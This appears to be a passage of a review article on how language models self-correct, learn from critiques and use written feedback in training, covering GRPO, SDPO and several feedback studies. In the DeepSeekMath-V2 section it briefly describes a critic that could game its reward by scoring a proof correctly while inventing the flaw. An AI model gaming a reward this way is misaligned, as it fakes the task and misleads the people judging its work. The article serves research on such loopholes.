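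Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering, so they may correct themselves before anyone sees an answer. DeepSeek-R1 did most of its checking during the first turn, with remarks such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". On later turns its reasoning was about 70 percent shorter and mostly confirmed what it had already written. A model may therefore gain little from a second turn even if it corrected itself a lot in the first.

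Zhang's study from September 2026 covers 29 models with downloadable weights, including some reasoning models. Asking the models to revise their answers lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ (a reading test), 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a causal reasoning test. In other cases the gains were large. One DeepSeek reasoning model with 14 billion parameters gained 6.5 points on GSM8K and changed only 4.2 percent of its correct answers to wrong ones.

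Llama 3.1 8B made the largest gain, from 17.4 to 43.0 percent on GSM8K, but this is less impressive than it looks because the model normally scores far higher than either figure. Something about the first prompt or the way the software read the answers probably held it back. Zhang also cut off the reasoning of Phi-4-reasoning-plus after 1,024 tokens, which affected about half its first answers. It repaired 27 answers and spoiled 31, but that is weak evidence of how it would do with a higher limit.

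The unqualified claim that models cannot correct their own reasoning is thus out of date, but asking a model to review its answer is still not a dependable way to improve it. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026 without guidance. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of these models nearly always follow feedback when it is exact and complete.

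### Training models to criticise

Training can improve the critic. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, began with a model that tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when a separate critic easily found flaws. They had mathematicians score proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (seriously flawed), and rewarded a critic for predicting those scores.

A critic could still earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the flaw. The researchers therefore trained another model to check whether the reported faults existed and justified the score, and multiplied the critic's reward by the result. The average quality of critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The checking model was used for both the reward and this measurement, so the improvement may be somewhat smaller than it appears.

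They then trained one model to write a proof and criticise it in the same answer:

reward = 0.76 · (score of the proof) + 0.24 · (quality of the self-critique)

A worthless proof scores 0.24 if the model critiques it honestly and accurately, and 0 if the model claims it is perfect. A complete proof that the model correctly judges complete scores 1. The model does best by finding and fixing its errors before it finishes.

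The model revised its proofs using only its own critiques, and on problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the proofs improved as the researchers raised the limit from one attempt to eight. With far more computation, starting from 64 proofs per problem and 64 critiques of each, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, as graded by experts. The best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues give the clearest counterexample to the pessimism of 2023, because the model received no outside hints while solving the problems. The outside information had come earlier, from the experts' scores used in training.

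A separate critique may help weak models too. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), adding a critique to the revision process raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on 500 competition problems from 55.6 to 58.0 percent, or 12 more correct answers.

### Measuring a critique

Researchers judge critiques mainly by how well they agree with experts, which errors they find and invent, and whether the revised answer improves. DeepSeek's loophole shows the limits of checking only for agreement on a score. Agreement about the critique itself is hard to get. OpenAI's contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when they had no known bug to refer to.

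A critic's accuracy is measured by two numbers, the share of faults it finds and the share of its comments that are right. Suppose a program has four faults. One critic makes ten comments and finds three of the faults, so it catches 75 percent of them, but only 30 percent of its comments are right. Another makes two comments, both right, and catches 50 percent of the faults. The longer critique may suit a programmer who can discard the false alarms, but a model revising automatically might act on all ten comments. OpenAI could adjust CriticGPT's balance between finding more faults and raising fewer false alarms by changing a bonus for extra comments, but did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

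Judging a critique by how much it improves the revised answer seems closest to what developers want. *RefCritic* (2025) describes a critic rewarded both for judging solutions correctly and for improving the revision. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) describes a method that rewards critiques that lead to preferred revisions, instead of scoring the critiques directly.

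An improved revision doesn't prove that the critique was good. The model might have improved the answer without it, as large models did in Constitutional AI. In Self-Refine, a third of the successful revisions followed critiques that were partly wrong. A correct critique can also fail if the writer cannot use it or the judge doesn't detect the repair. For these reasons, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) proposes training a critic for a particular writer and updating it as the writer improves.

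The measures can therefore rank the same critiques differently. An accurate critique that names only one of the counting program's two faults may lead to a revision that still fails. A critique such as "This is badly written, start again" identifies no fault, but the new attempt may happen to be correct. A fair test would give the same writer the same first answer, ask for several revisions with and without the critique, and count the errors fixed and the correct parts made wrong.

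## Turning written feedback into training signals

In programming and mathematics, developers can often check each answer automatically and use the result as the reward in training, so they don't need a critique. More recent methods add written feedback to this training or replace the reward with it.

### Checkable rewards and groups of attempts

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the reward. For mathematics, it compares the final answer with the known one, and for code, it runs tests. The reward is usually 1 for full success and 0 otherwise, so code that fails one test out of fifty gets 0, the same as an empty file.

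The standard form of GRPO goes one step further than the simple one, and divides each attempt's difference from the group average by the standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average of r₁, …, r_K) / standard deviation of r₁, …, r_K

Researchers call A the advantage. If one attempt in eight succeeds, that attempt gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If four succeed, each success gets +1 and each failure gets −1. The division therefore gives extra weight to rare successes, so some researchers leave it out.

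GRPO also limits how far one batch of attempts can change the model. Let w be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Training raises

min( w · A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip keeps w within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, a token in a successful attempt gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20 percent.

The model still learns nothing from groups in which every attempt fails. If each of K attempts succeeds with probability p, these make up (1 − p)^K of all groups. With eight attempts, that is 10 percent of groups at p = 0.25 but 92 percent at p = 0.01. The model therefore learns least from the hard problems it most needs to learn. Sampling more attempts helps, but Song and colleagues show that the number required grows roughly as 1/p. GRPO also ignores any detailed error reports the tests produce for the failed attempts.

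### Scoring an attempt again after feedback

Hübotter and colleagues use those reports in Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Self-distillation trains a model to match the predictions it makes when it has extra information.

The model first attempts the problem as usual. The researchers then put the problem and the feedback in a new prompt, followed by the attempt. The model doesn't write a second answer. It only recalculates the probability of each possible next token at every point in the first one. They call the model with feedback the self-teacher and the model without it the student, and training moves the student towards the self-teacher:

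loss = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, f, y_<t) )

Here x is the problem, f is the feedback, y_<t is the attempt up to position t, and KL is the divergence that also limits drift in RLHF. The loss updates only the student, because training could otherwise reduce the loss by teaching the model to ignore the feedback.

The two methods differ in the advantage they give each token:

GRPO: A = rᵢ − average reward of the group

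SDPO: Aₜ(v) = log( π(v | x, f, y_<t) / π(v | x, y_<t) )

GRPO's value is the same throughout an attempt, while SDPO calculates one for every candidate token v at every position. Take two tokens from the faulty program `return list(range(n))`, and suppose the feedback is "input 5, expected 1 2 3 4 5, got 0 1 2 3 4":

| Token | Student's probability | Self-teacher's probability | SDPO advantage | GRPO advantage, one of four passes | GRPO advantage, all four fail |
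|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `list` | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| `n` after `range(` | 0.75 | 0.10 | −2.01 | −0.25 | 0 |

The probability of the token `1`, which this attempt did not use, rises from 0.25 to 0.90, giving the token an advantage of +1.28. SDPO therefore leaves `list` unchanged and shifts probability from `n` to `1`, even if no attempt has passed.

The self-teacher works best when it changes slowly. When Hübotter and colleagues used the current model as the self-teacher, with no limit on how fast it changed, accuracy peaked at 36.1 percent before training broke down. A self-teacher frozen at the start reached 48.8 percent, and two that changed slowly reached 49.3 and 50.6 percent.

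The main test used 131 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9 percent before training, 41.2 percent after GRPO and 48.8 percent after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. Training used half of each problem's tests, and evaluation used all of them. The problems were the same in both, which mattered a good deal.

SDPO might do better than GRPO because it has more information or because it treats each token separately. To find out, the researchers averaged SDPO's advantages over each attempt, so that every token in it got the same value. This version still beat GRPO but did worse than full SDPO, so both factors seem to contribute.

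SDPO did only slightly better than GRPO with the smaller Qwen3 models, and it did worse with Qwen2.5-1.5B. These results are consistent with the method depending on how well the model can interpret feedback.

They also trained on individual problems so hard that 64 ordinary attempts almost never produced a solution. SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2 percent of runs, compared with 41.5 percent for repeated sampling and 35.6 percent for a long conversation containing the same feedback. Until its first success, SDPO had only error output to learn from, so this is the paper's clearest evidence that a model can learn from errors alone, though it covers only nine problems.

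### Imitating revisions and predicting critiques

Song and colleagues study critiques that are available during training but not when people use the model. They call this setting reinforcement learning from text feedback and propose two methods, each added to ordinary reinforcement learning.

In the first, the model imitates its own revisions, much as in imitation learning from language feedback. The difference is that bad revisions count too, because each one has a weight:

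weight = reward of the revision − average reward of the first attempts

If a quarter of the first attempts succeed and every revision does, each revision gets a weight of 0.75. GRPO would compare the revisions with one another and give each a weight of 0, so the model would learn nothing when the critiques worked best. A failed revision would get −0.25.

The model wrote the revisions with a critique in its prompt, so they don't strictly represent what it would write without one. Multiplying each weight by a ratio of probabilities would correct for this, but the ratio is a product over hundreds of tokens and varies enormously. Song and colleagues found that leaving it out introduced some bias but made training more stable and improved the results.

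The second method combines the reinforcement learning with critique prediction, which Weston had tried with a small network. Critique prediction doesn't use corrected answers. The trained model can also criticise its own answers during use, which improved them for a few rounds.

Llama 3.1 8B was the learner, and Qwen3 235B wrote the critiques. The table gives scores for first answers. Scores are percentages, except on the two writing tests, which use a scale from 1 to 10. DAPO and DeepMath are sets of training problems.

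| Test | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO over two turns | Imitating revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (puzzles) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024, trained on DAPO | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
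| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME 2024, trained on DeepMath | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains are very large on two of the puzzles and modest in mathematics. On Binary Matrix, two-turn GRPO did nearly as well, so the new methods account for little of the gain there. AIME has only 30 problems, so differences of a point or two are hard to interpret.

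The critic was also about 30 times the size of the learner, so Song and colleagues were comparing ordinary GRPO with GRPO plus help from a much stronger model. They did not train the learner on the larger model's own solutions for comparison, which would have shown whether critiques are a good way to use that help.

### Which part of the feedback helps

Both research teams varied the feedback while keeping the training method the same. Hübotter and colleagues changed the self-teacher's prompt and trained for up to 60 steps:

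| Added to the self-teacher's prompt | Self-teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error output | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| The model's own successful attempt | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the original attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

In FELT's terms, error output is mostly information about learner status, and a successful attempt is goal feedback. The differences between the students are much larger than the variation of about one point between runs, so either kind of feedback helps this model learn these problems, and using both helps more.

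It is less clear why adding error output raised the student's accuracy from 42.6 to 48.3 percent when it barely changed the self-teacher's. In SDPO's standard prompt, the self-teacher sees error output only if no attempt in the group succeeded. If the researchers kept that rule here, "both" means a solution for some problems and error output for the others. The student's gain would then come from problems that otherwise had no feedback, which are the ones where GRPO stalls. That would explain why the student improved much more than the self-teacher. It would also mean that the experiment did not test whether a model learns more from seeing both an error message and a solution for the same problem.

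The last row tests context, since the original attempt contains no judgement. Showing a model its failed attempt can evidently make it more likely to repeat the mistake. With the attempt in the prompt, the self-teacher's new answers produced the same output as the failed attempt 30.0 percent of the time, compared with 10.1 percent without it. The student's answers also became less varied.

The feedback in the prompts was never just that the attempt had failed, so we can't tell whether a model learns more from "division by zero, line 73" than from "wrong".

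Song and colleagues did include such a condition, replacing each critique with one sentence telling the model whether its previous answer was correct. On Knights and Knaves and MATH500, imitating revisions worked better with full critiques. They report the results only as curves, so the size of the difference is hard to state. With two-turn GRPO, the critique made little difference to first answers on Knights and Knaves, presumably because that method has no direct way to transfer improvements in the second answer to the first.

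This comparison isolates what a critique adds to a verdict, since the learner, the rewards and the method stayed the same. The short sentence giving the verdict may have added almost nothing. By default the exchange ended once an answer was correct, so the model would have known it was wrong from being asked again.

The comparison doesn't show which part of the critique mattered. A critique may point to the faulty step, state a rule or reveal the answer, and it is also longer than the sentence that replaced it. A critique of a different answer would have been a useful control for length. The test covered only imitation and ordinary two-turn training, so it provides no evidence about predicting critiques.

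In some experiments, error output has not helped. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied SDPO to KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics processors. The score was 26.3 percent with execution feedback and 30.4 percent with the prompt alone. The score was lower with feedback in all three runs, but scores varied between runs by far more than four points, so the result is better evidence that feedback didn't help than that it did harm.

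Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, offer a possible explanation. They allowed only one attempt per problem, so they never had another successful attempt to show the self-teacher. SDPO did much worse at labelling items in financial filings than it had with eight attempts. They then had the model write a short diagnosis of each failure and keep a list of lessons from earlier ones. With these in the self-teacher's prompt, one attempt gave better results than eight had without them.

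The same model wrote the diagnosis from the same error output, so the diagnosis added no new outside information. It seems that the model could interpret the error when asked, but that re-scoring its attempt did not make it do so. The list of lessons complicates this interpretation because it carries information from one problem to the next. Even so, the result fits the distinction between information a learner receives and information it can use.

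### The case for a scalar reward

A reward of 1 or 0 carries little information, but it measures what developers want to increase. Averaged over enough attempts, training on it raises the expected reward, however the model interprets an error message. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO lacks this property. For instance, the remark "Don't include n" made the self-teacher penalize a program that would have passed a test of the literal request.

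*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that moving a model towards an ideal teacher changes the weights in the same direction as training on the reward. An ideal teacher would multiply the probability of every successful answer by the same factor relative to the unsuccessful ones.

To see how close real self-teachers come, they compared the update that each method would make on training problems with the update that would most increase the reward on new problems. A cosine similarity of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and a negative value means that a small step along the method's update would make the model worse on the new problems. For Qwen3-8B, GRPO's similarity was +0.12 and SDPO's was −0.17. For two other models, SDPO's similarity was slightly positive but lower than GRPO's, and for one of them it was too uncertain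 to distinguish from zero.

SDPO's updates varied far less between runs than GRPO's, so the method gives the steady signal that Hübotter and colleagues wanted. For Qwen3-8B, however, that signal was in the wrong direction. The measurement covers only the first step from the untrained model, so it can't show what happens later in training.

A reward is unbiased only with respect to the goal someone wrote down. If the only test for the counting program is n = 0, the faulty version passes and GRPO rewards it too, though a reviewer's critique could still point out the fault.

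### Results on new problems

Adhinarta and colleagues also repeated the LiveCodeBench experiment. They trained on half of the problems and kept the other half for testing. After 200 steps, accuracy on the new problems had changed as follows:

| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 points | −2.5 points |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 points | −0.5 points |
| Olmo 3 7B | +2.6 points | −9.9 points |

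In a replication, SDPO again led early on the training problems. After 80 steps, Qwen3-8B passed the tests used in training on 48.6 percent of problems with SDPO and 43.8 percent with GRPO. GRPO caught up after about 160 steps with both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. SDPO also left Qwen3-14B with fewer distinct solutions to each problem.

*TISD* (2026) reports a similar average for SDPO, 49.2 percent over the same three models after 80 updates. Its own method, which lets the student continue from a token that the teacher preferred, reached 50.4 percent. The original 48.8 percent is therefore reproducible, but it measures how quickly a model learns a particular set of problems and is poor evidence that the model has become a better programmer.

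The new split left only about 65 problems for training, few enough to memorise easily over 200 steps. SDPO might generalise better from a larger training set. But GRPO trained on the same problems and still improved on new ones, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation.

Hübotter and colleagues also reported that SDPO did better than GRPO on science questions and tool use, averaging 70.2 percent against 66.6. These experiments used separate test questions, and the only feedback was a successful attempt. In the replication with Qwen3-8B, the two methods were about level, at 66.1 and 67.0 percent. Training with SDPO on one science subject also lowered average accuracy on the other subjects and tool use by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while training with GRPO raised it slightly.

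Another self-distillation method gives the teacher a worked solution from a textbook or dataset. Adhinarta and colleagues ran a control missing from the earlier tests, in which the teacher received a solution to a different problem. Qwen3-8B, answering competition questions without its thinking mode, scored 19.3 percent before training, 33.1 percent after training with matching solutions, and 33.2 percent after training with mismatched ones. It reached 44.6 percent when the teacher received no solution. The student was mostly learning to reason at length, as its teacher did with thinking mode switched on.

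Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found the same pattern and investigated why. Giving a 4-billion-parameter model a worked solution raised its accuracy from 1.1 to 64.2 percent on problems it had failed twelve times. But when they showed models of three sizes a partly finished answer containing a mistake, the models recognised the mistake only 13.0 to 25.5 percent of the time, even when given the solution. A teacher may therefore be able to copy the right answer from a solution but still be unable to judge an answer it didn't write.

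These results concern worked solutions. An error message identifies a symptom directly, so the model has less to infer. Nobody has yet run an equally careful control with error messages from different programs.

### Combining rewards with written feedback

Developers can also use both signals. Hübotter and colleagues tested a weighted sum:

A = λ · A(GRPO) + (1 − λ) · A(SDPO), with λ = 0.9

In the two-token example with one success in four, `list` gets −0.23 and `n` gets −0.43. If all four attempts fail, `list` gets 0 and `n` gets −0.20, so the model still learns something. Adding the reward signal to SDPO's did much better than SDPO alone on the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, and slightly worse on Qwen3-8B. Hübotter and colleagues suggest that the reward can harm strong models. That conclusion seems premature because it rests on results from the training problems, where SDPO looks best.

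Another approach uses feedback to produce a successful answer and then applies GRPO as usual. GOLF, introduced in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), puts all the failed attempts at a problem and their critiques into one prompt, and the model writes new answers. If the whole group failed and one of the new answers succeeds, that answer replaces a failed attempt. In a group of eight, the advantages then go from all zero to +0.875 for the new answer and −0.125 for each of the other seven.

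GOLF reduced the number of groups in which no attempt succeeded by 32 percent. On AIME 2025, it raised Qwen3-8B's score to 41.7 percent, compared with 38.0 percent for GRPO. On the original LiveCodeBench set-up, GOLF scored 47.7, SDPO 47.5 and GRPO 44.1, so how the error output was used made little difference there.

The researchers also removed each kind of feedback in turn. Without critiques, average scores fell by 18.9 percent in chat and writing, 4.9 percent in mathematics and 3.6 percent in following instructions. Without the other failed attempts, scores fell by 12.2, 6.6 and 2.0 percent in the same three areas. Other attempts may be more useful than critiques in mathematics because one failed solution can contain a step that another lacks. The mathematics critic had access to the correct answers, so its critiques were probably better than most developers could obtain.

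Predicting feedback also seems to need a second training objective alongside it. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) trained agents both to predict how their environment would respond and to learn from that response by self-distillation. Each kind of training improved the other, but agents trained only to predict did worse than the untrained model. Song and colleagues had also kept the reward when they trained a model to predict critiques.

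### Making feedback part of the prompt

Some methods keep the feedback in the prompt during training. A feedback-conditioned policy, π(y | x, f), learns which answers y to a request x tend to receive feedback f. For the counting program, it would learn to write `range(n)` when the prompt includes "the list starts at 0" and `range(1, n + 1)` when it includes "correct and concise". After training, developers put the favourable comment before every real request. Tayal and colleagues credit Luo and colleagues (2025) with formalising this idea for free-form feedback, and place it at the end of their scale where training preserves the most of the feedback's original text.

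The method can learn from failures without a reward, but it treats the comment as a description of the whole answer. Unlike SDPO, it doesn't use the comment to identify which tokens caused the failure. Tayal and colleagues also warn that models trained with critiques in the prompt may learn to follow them even when they are wrong.

In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) train a model to make better use of feedback. The term "social meta-learning" comes from research on how children learn to learn from other people. A student model works on a problem for up to four turns with a teacher model that is given the answer or the test results. GRPO then compares eight whole conversations, with a higher reward for solving the problem earlier.

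After Gemma 3 12B was trained this way on mathematics, it kept improving for up to ten turns. It also did better on coding problems when given feedback. Its first answers to these problems were about as good as before, so the gain came from using feedback better. A stronger teacher during training made little difference, which suggests that the model learned a general skill and didn't just absorb the teacher's knowledge.

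The skill also carried over to mathematics problems that a simulated user revealed piece by piece. The untrained model solved 62.7 percent of these, a model trained on single answers 63.7 percent, and the conversation-trained model 69.9 percent. Cook and colleagues then added an earlier training stage in which the model imitated conversations containing useful questions. After both stages, the model made far fewer premature guesses and was more than five times as likely to ask for the missing information.

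## Do models act on correct feedback? Three controlled experiments

Suppose a model revises the faulty counting program after a critique and the new version is still wrong. If the critique named only one of the two errors and the model fixed that one, the critic needs to improve. If the critique named both and the model wrote `range(n)` again, the model needs to get better at using criticism. A success rate can't distinguish these cases because both count as failures.

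Madaan and colleagues blamed the critique for nearly all the failed revisions they read in Self-Refine, where a model criticised its own work without outside information. That finding doesn't show what happens when the feedback is right. Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested this by controlling part of the process. One gave the critic the correct answer, another used programs to list every remaining error, and the third kept the critic's judgement the same while changing how it was presented.

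### Critics that know the answer

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini advise other models on problems they had got wrong. GPT-4.1 mini saw the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full worked solution. It had to explain the mistake without revealing the answer, and a filter masked the answer if it appeared. The other model then tried again, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in its prompt, for up to ten rounds. The exchange stopped at the first correct answer, so accuracy could not fall between rounds.

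The solvers were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. They worked on nine tasks. Two were competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), two were trivia, and three were multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU, MMLU Pro and GPQA). The other two were multiplication of five-digit numbers, one in base 10 and one in base 16.

Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. After ten rounds, even the best solvers were 15 to 25 percent less accurate on AIME, and 3 to 8 percent less accurate on GPQA, than an ideal solver that used all the feedback it received. Both versions of Claude became almost perfect at ordinary multiplication, but no model got more than 20 percent of the base-16 problems right.

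The ceiling seems to depend on why the remaining attempts failed, though the paper gives no formula for it. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, sorted Claude's persistent errors by cause. It attributed 63 to 72 percent of the errors on TriviaQA and MMLU Pro to "feedback resistance", and 86 to 100 percent of those on AIME and GPQA. Most of the rest came from poor feedback. Two human annotators agreed with 96 percent of the labels they checked. Some of these percentages are probably based on only a handful of problems, especially on AIME.

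"Resistance" may be the wrong word for some of these failures. One of the paper's examples asks which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, or Green Revolution. Llama 4 Scout answers wheat, which the answer key rejects. The critic replies that the revolution began with "a specific cereal" but gives no reason to rule out wheat, and Scout answers wheat again. Historians usually trace the Green Revolution to wheat breeding in Mexico, so Scout had good grounds for its answer. In base-16 multiplication, a solver might accept every correction and still be unable to do the arithmetic. The instructions for o4-mini included a label for problems beyond the solver's ability, but it is hard to tell inability from resistance in a transcript.

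The multiple-choice questions provide better evidence. GPQA has four options, so a solver that crossed off each rejected option would be right by the fourth attempt. But when Llama 4 Maverick was told only that its answer was wrong, it had solved only about 86 percent of the questions after ten rounds. On MMLU and MMLU Pro, the researchers saw solvers repeatedly return to the same one or two options. Vague or mistaken feedback can't explain this, because a solver only needed to know that an answer was wrong to rule it out.

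Fuller feedback did help. With GPT-4.1 mini's explanations, Maverick scored 96.5 percent on GPQA and 73.3 percent on AIME. It had scored about 47 percent on AIME when told only that it was wrong. The explanations raised Llama 4 Scout's AIME score by 33 points and Llama 3.3's by 27. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that full critiques worked better than bare verdicts in some kinds of training. On AIME, however, the filter hid only the final answer, so a critic with the worked solution could lead the solver through most of the steps, which may account for part of the gain.

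### Possible causes of the resistance

Asking the solvers about the feedback did not help, because in more than 95 percent of cases they said they understood it, and in more than 96 percent they said they would change their view. In one problem, a point is chosen at random inside a rectangle, and the solver has to find the probability that it is closer to the centre than to any corner, which is 1/2. Llama 4 Scout assumed that the points closer to the centre form a smaller rectangle and answered 1/4. The critic explained that the boundaries are generally slanted. Scout agreed and said its understanding had changed, but then described a small square and answered 1/4 again.

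The researchers also tried to stop the solvers from repeating themselves. Choosing tokens more randomly in each round made the answers more varied but hardly more accurate. They then had the solver generate 25 answers at a time and discarded any it had already tried. This worked better, though accuracy stayed below the ceiling.

Confidence is the most promising explanation, but the evidence is less clear than it looks. The researchers drew 50 answers from the model, grouped those with the same final answer, and calculated the semantic entropy

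H = −Σ P(C) · log P(C)

where P(C) is the probability of group C. If all 50 answers agree, H is 0, and if they split evenly between two answers, H is about 0.69. Improvement was measured as the share of the possible gain that the model achieved:

improvement = (final accuracy − initial accuracy) / (1 − initial accuracy)

This rose from almost nothing at low entropy to between 0.4 and 0.8 at higher entropy, so models improved least where their answers were most consistent. However, the researchers sampled the 50 answers with the feedback already in the prompt. A model that gives the same wrong answer 50 times after reading a correction has low entropy because it hasn't acted on the correction, so entropy partly measures the same failure to improve that it is meant to explain.

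A different measure of confidence, based on the probability of the tokens in the first answer, had no consistent relation to improvement. The choice of measure may explain a contradiction in how Jiang and colleagues describe their results. They list confidence among the causes they ruled out in the paper's introduction, but write in the conference abstract that it predicts resistance.

They found less support for three other explanations, including how well known the subject was and how hard the problem was. Llama 3.3 was no more resistant to feedback on questions about well-known subjects, as measured by visits to the relevant Wikipedia pages. Harder problems did not consistently produce more resistance either. Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit, though that comparison covers only one model and one kind of problem.

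The researchers also checked for questions that no model ever solved. Of the 141 five-digit multiplications that at least one Llama model never solved, all three failed on only one. On GPQA, all three failed on 2 of 29. The share was higher on AIME, at 5 of 14, so a few of its problems may have been too hard for all three models.

### Programs that list every error

A critic that knows the answer can still give poor advice. Haitong Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* by using tasks that a program can check completely. After each draft, the program reported every requirement the text still failed to meet. The same program checked whether the final text succeeded, so the feedback could not be wrong or incomplete.

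The researchers tested 19 models on three families of requirements, with 480 tasks in each:

- Exact length: the text must have a given number of words, between 10 and 500, and include three to five given words or phrases.
- Lexical: given words must appear, either anywhere, at particular positions or at the ends of sentences. Some tasks also set the number of words or sentences.
- Compositional: the text must have a given number of sentences, and either avoid certain words or keep each sentence within a range of lengths.

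If a draft had 57 words and the target was 50, the program would give both numbers, instruct the model to delete seven words and name any missing phrase. A draft succeeded only if it met every requirement. Each model could revise its draft up to eight times. Every task was possible, because people had already written texts that met the same requirements.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by eight of the models. The mean in the last column covers the three families after eight revisions:

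| Model | Exact length, first draft | Exact length, one revision | Exact length, eight revisions | Lexical, eight revisions | Compositional, eight revisions | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 32.4 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 42.4 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 | 25.1 | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 12.5 | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
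| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 42.9 | 86.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 | 8.4 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 | 3.1 | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

Even GPT-5.6 Sol needed several rounds to reach an exact length. Its first revision fixed only about 29 percent of the failed drafts, although the feedback stated exactly how many words to add or remove. It eventually did so well because its revisions kept getting closer to the target length.

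The ranking doesn't follow size. Llama 3.1 8B did better overall than the 70-billion-parameter version and far better than Qwen3 32B. The set-up may partly explain this. The researchers switched off thinking mode wherever they could in the models they ran themselves, which could have held back the Qwen3 models. Formatting also matters a great deal. On exact length, Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.0 percent with its own chat format but only 47.7 percent when given the same tasks as plain text.

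### Revising the same draft

A model might do well here only because its first drafts need less repair. To check, the researchers gave the same drafts to different models, using 240 of the exact-length tasks. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with three other models of roughly similar size:

| Other model | Llama's drafts, revised by Llama | Llama's drafts, revised by the other model | Other model's drafts, revised by Llama | Other model's drafts, revised by itself |
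|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 76.2% | 17.1% | 84.6% | 15.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.2% | 33.8% | 81.2% | 25.4% |
| GLM-4 9B | 76.2% | 12.9% | 85.4% | 8.3% |

Changing the reviser made a difference of 42 to 77 points, far more than changing the draft did. The feedback was complete and the starting text identical, so the gap must come from how the models revise. The researchers chose the exact-length tasks because these small models differed most on them, and the gaps would probably be narrower on the other task families.

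### Requested and actual changes

Word counts make it possible to measure how a model responds to a particular request. If a draft has W words and the target is N, the error is d = W − N and the requested change is −d. If the model changes the length by a words, then

new error = d + a

If a draft has 60 words and the target is 50, the request is −10. A model that deletes 4 words still has 6 too many. A model that deletes 25 moves in the right direction but ends up 15 words short, further from the target than before.

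Haitong Jiang and colleagues varied only the target word count for each draft, requesting between 1 and 50 words more or fewer. For each model, they plotted the median change in word count against the requested change. A model that made every requested change exactly would produce a straight line on which the two are equal. The researchers drew the curves from 24 texts and found similar curves for 48 others.

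The models failed in different ways. Llama 3.1 8B changed the word count in the right direction 90 percent of the time. Qwen3 8B did so only 47 percent of the time and left the word count unchanged in half of all cases. Qwen3 32B could delete too much when asked to shorten a text and add too little when asked to lengthen it. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a median change of zero for every request between −10 and +20 words.

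Post-training probably accounts for some of this. Llama 3.1 8B moved in the right direction 90 percent of the time with instruction training, but only 31 percent without it. Instruction training had a different effect on Qwen3 8B, which then increased the error much less often but left the word count unchanged more often.

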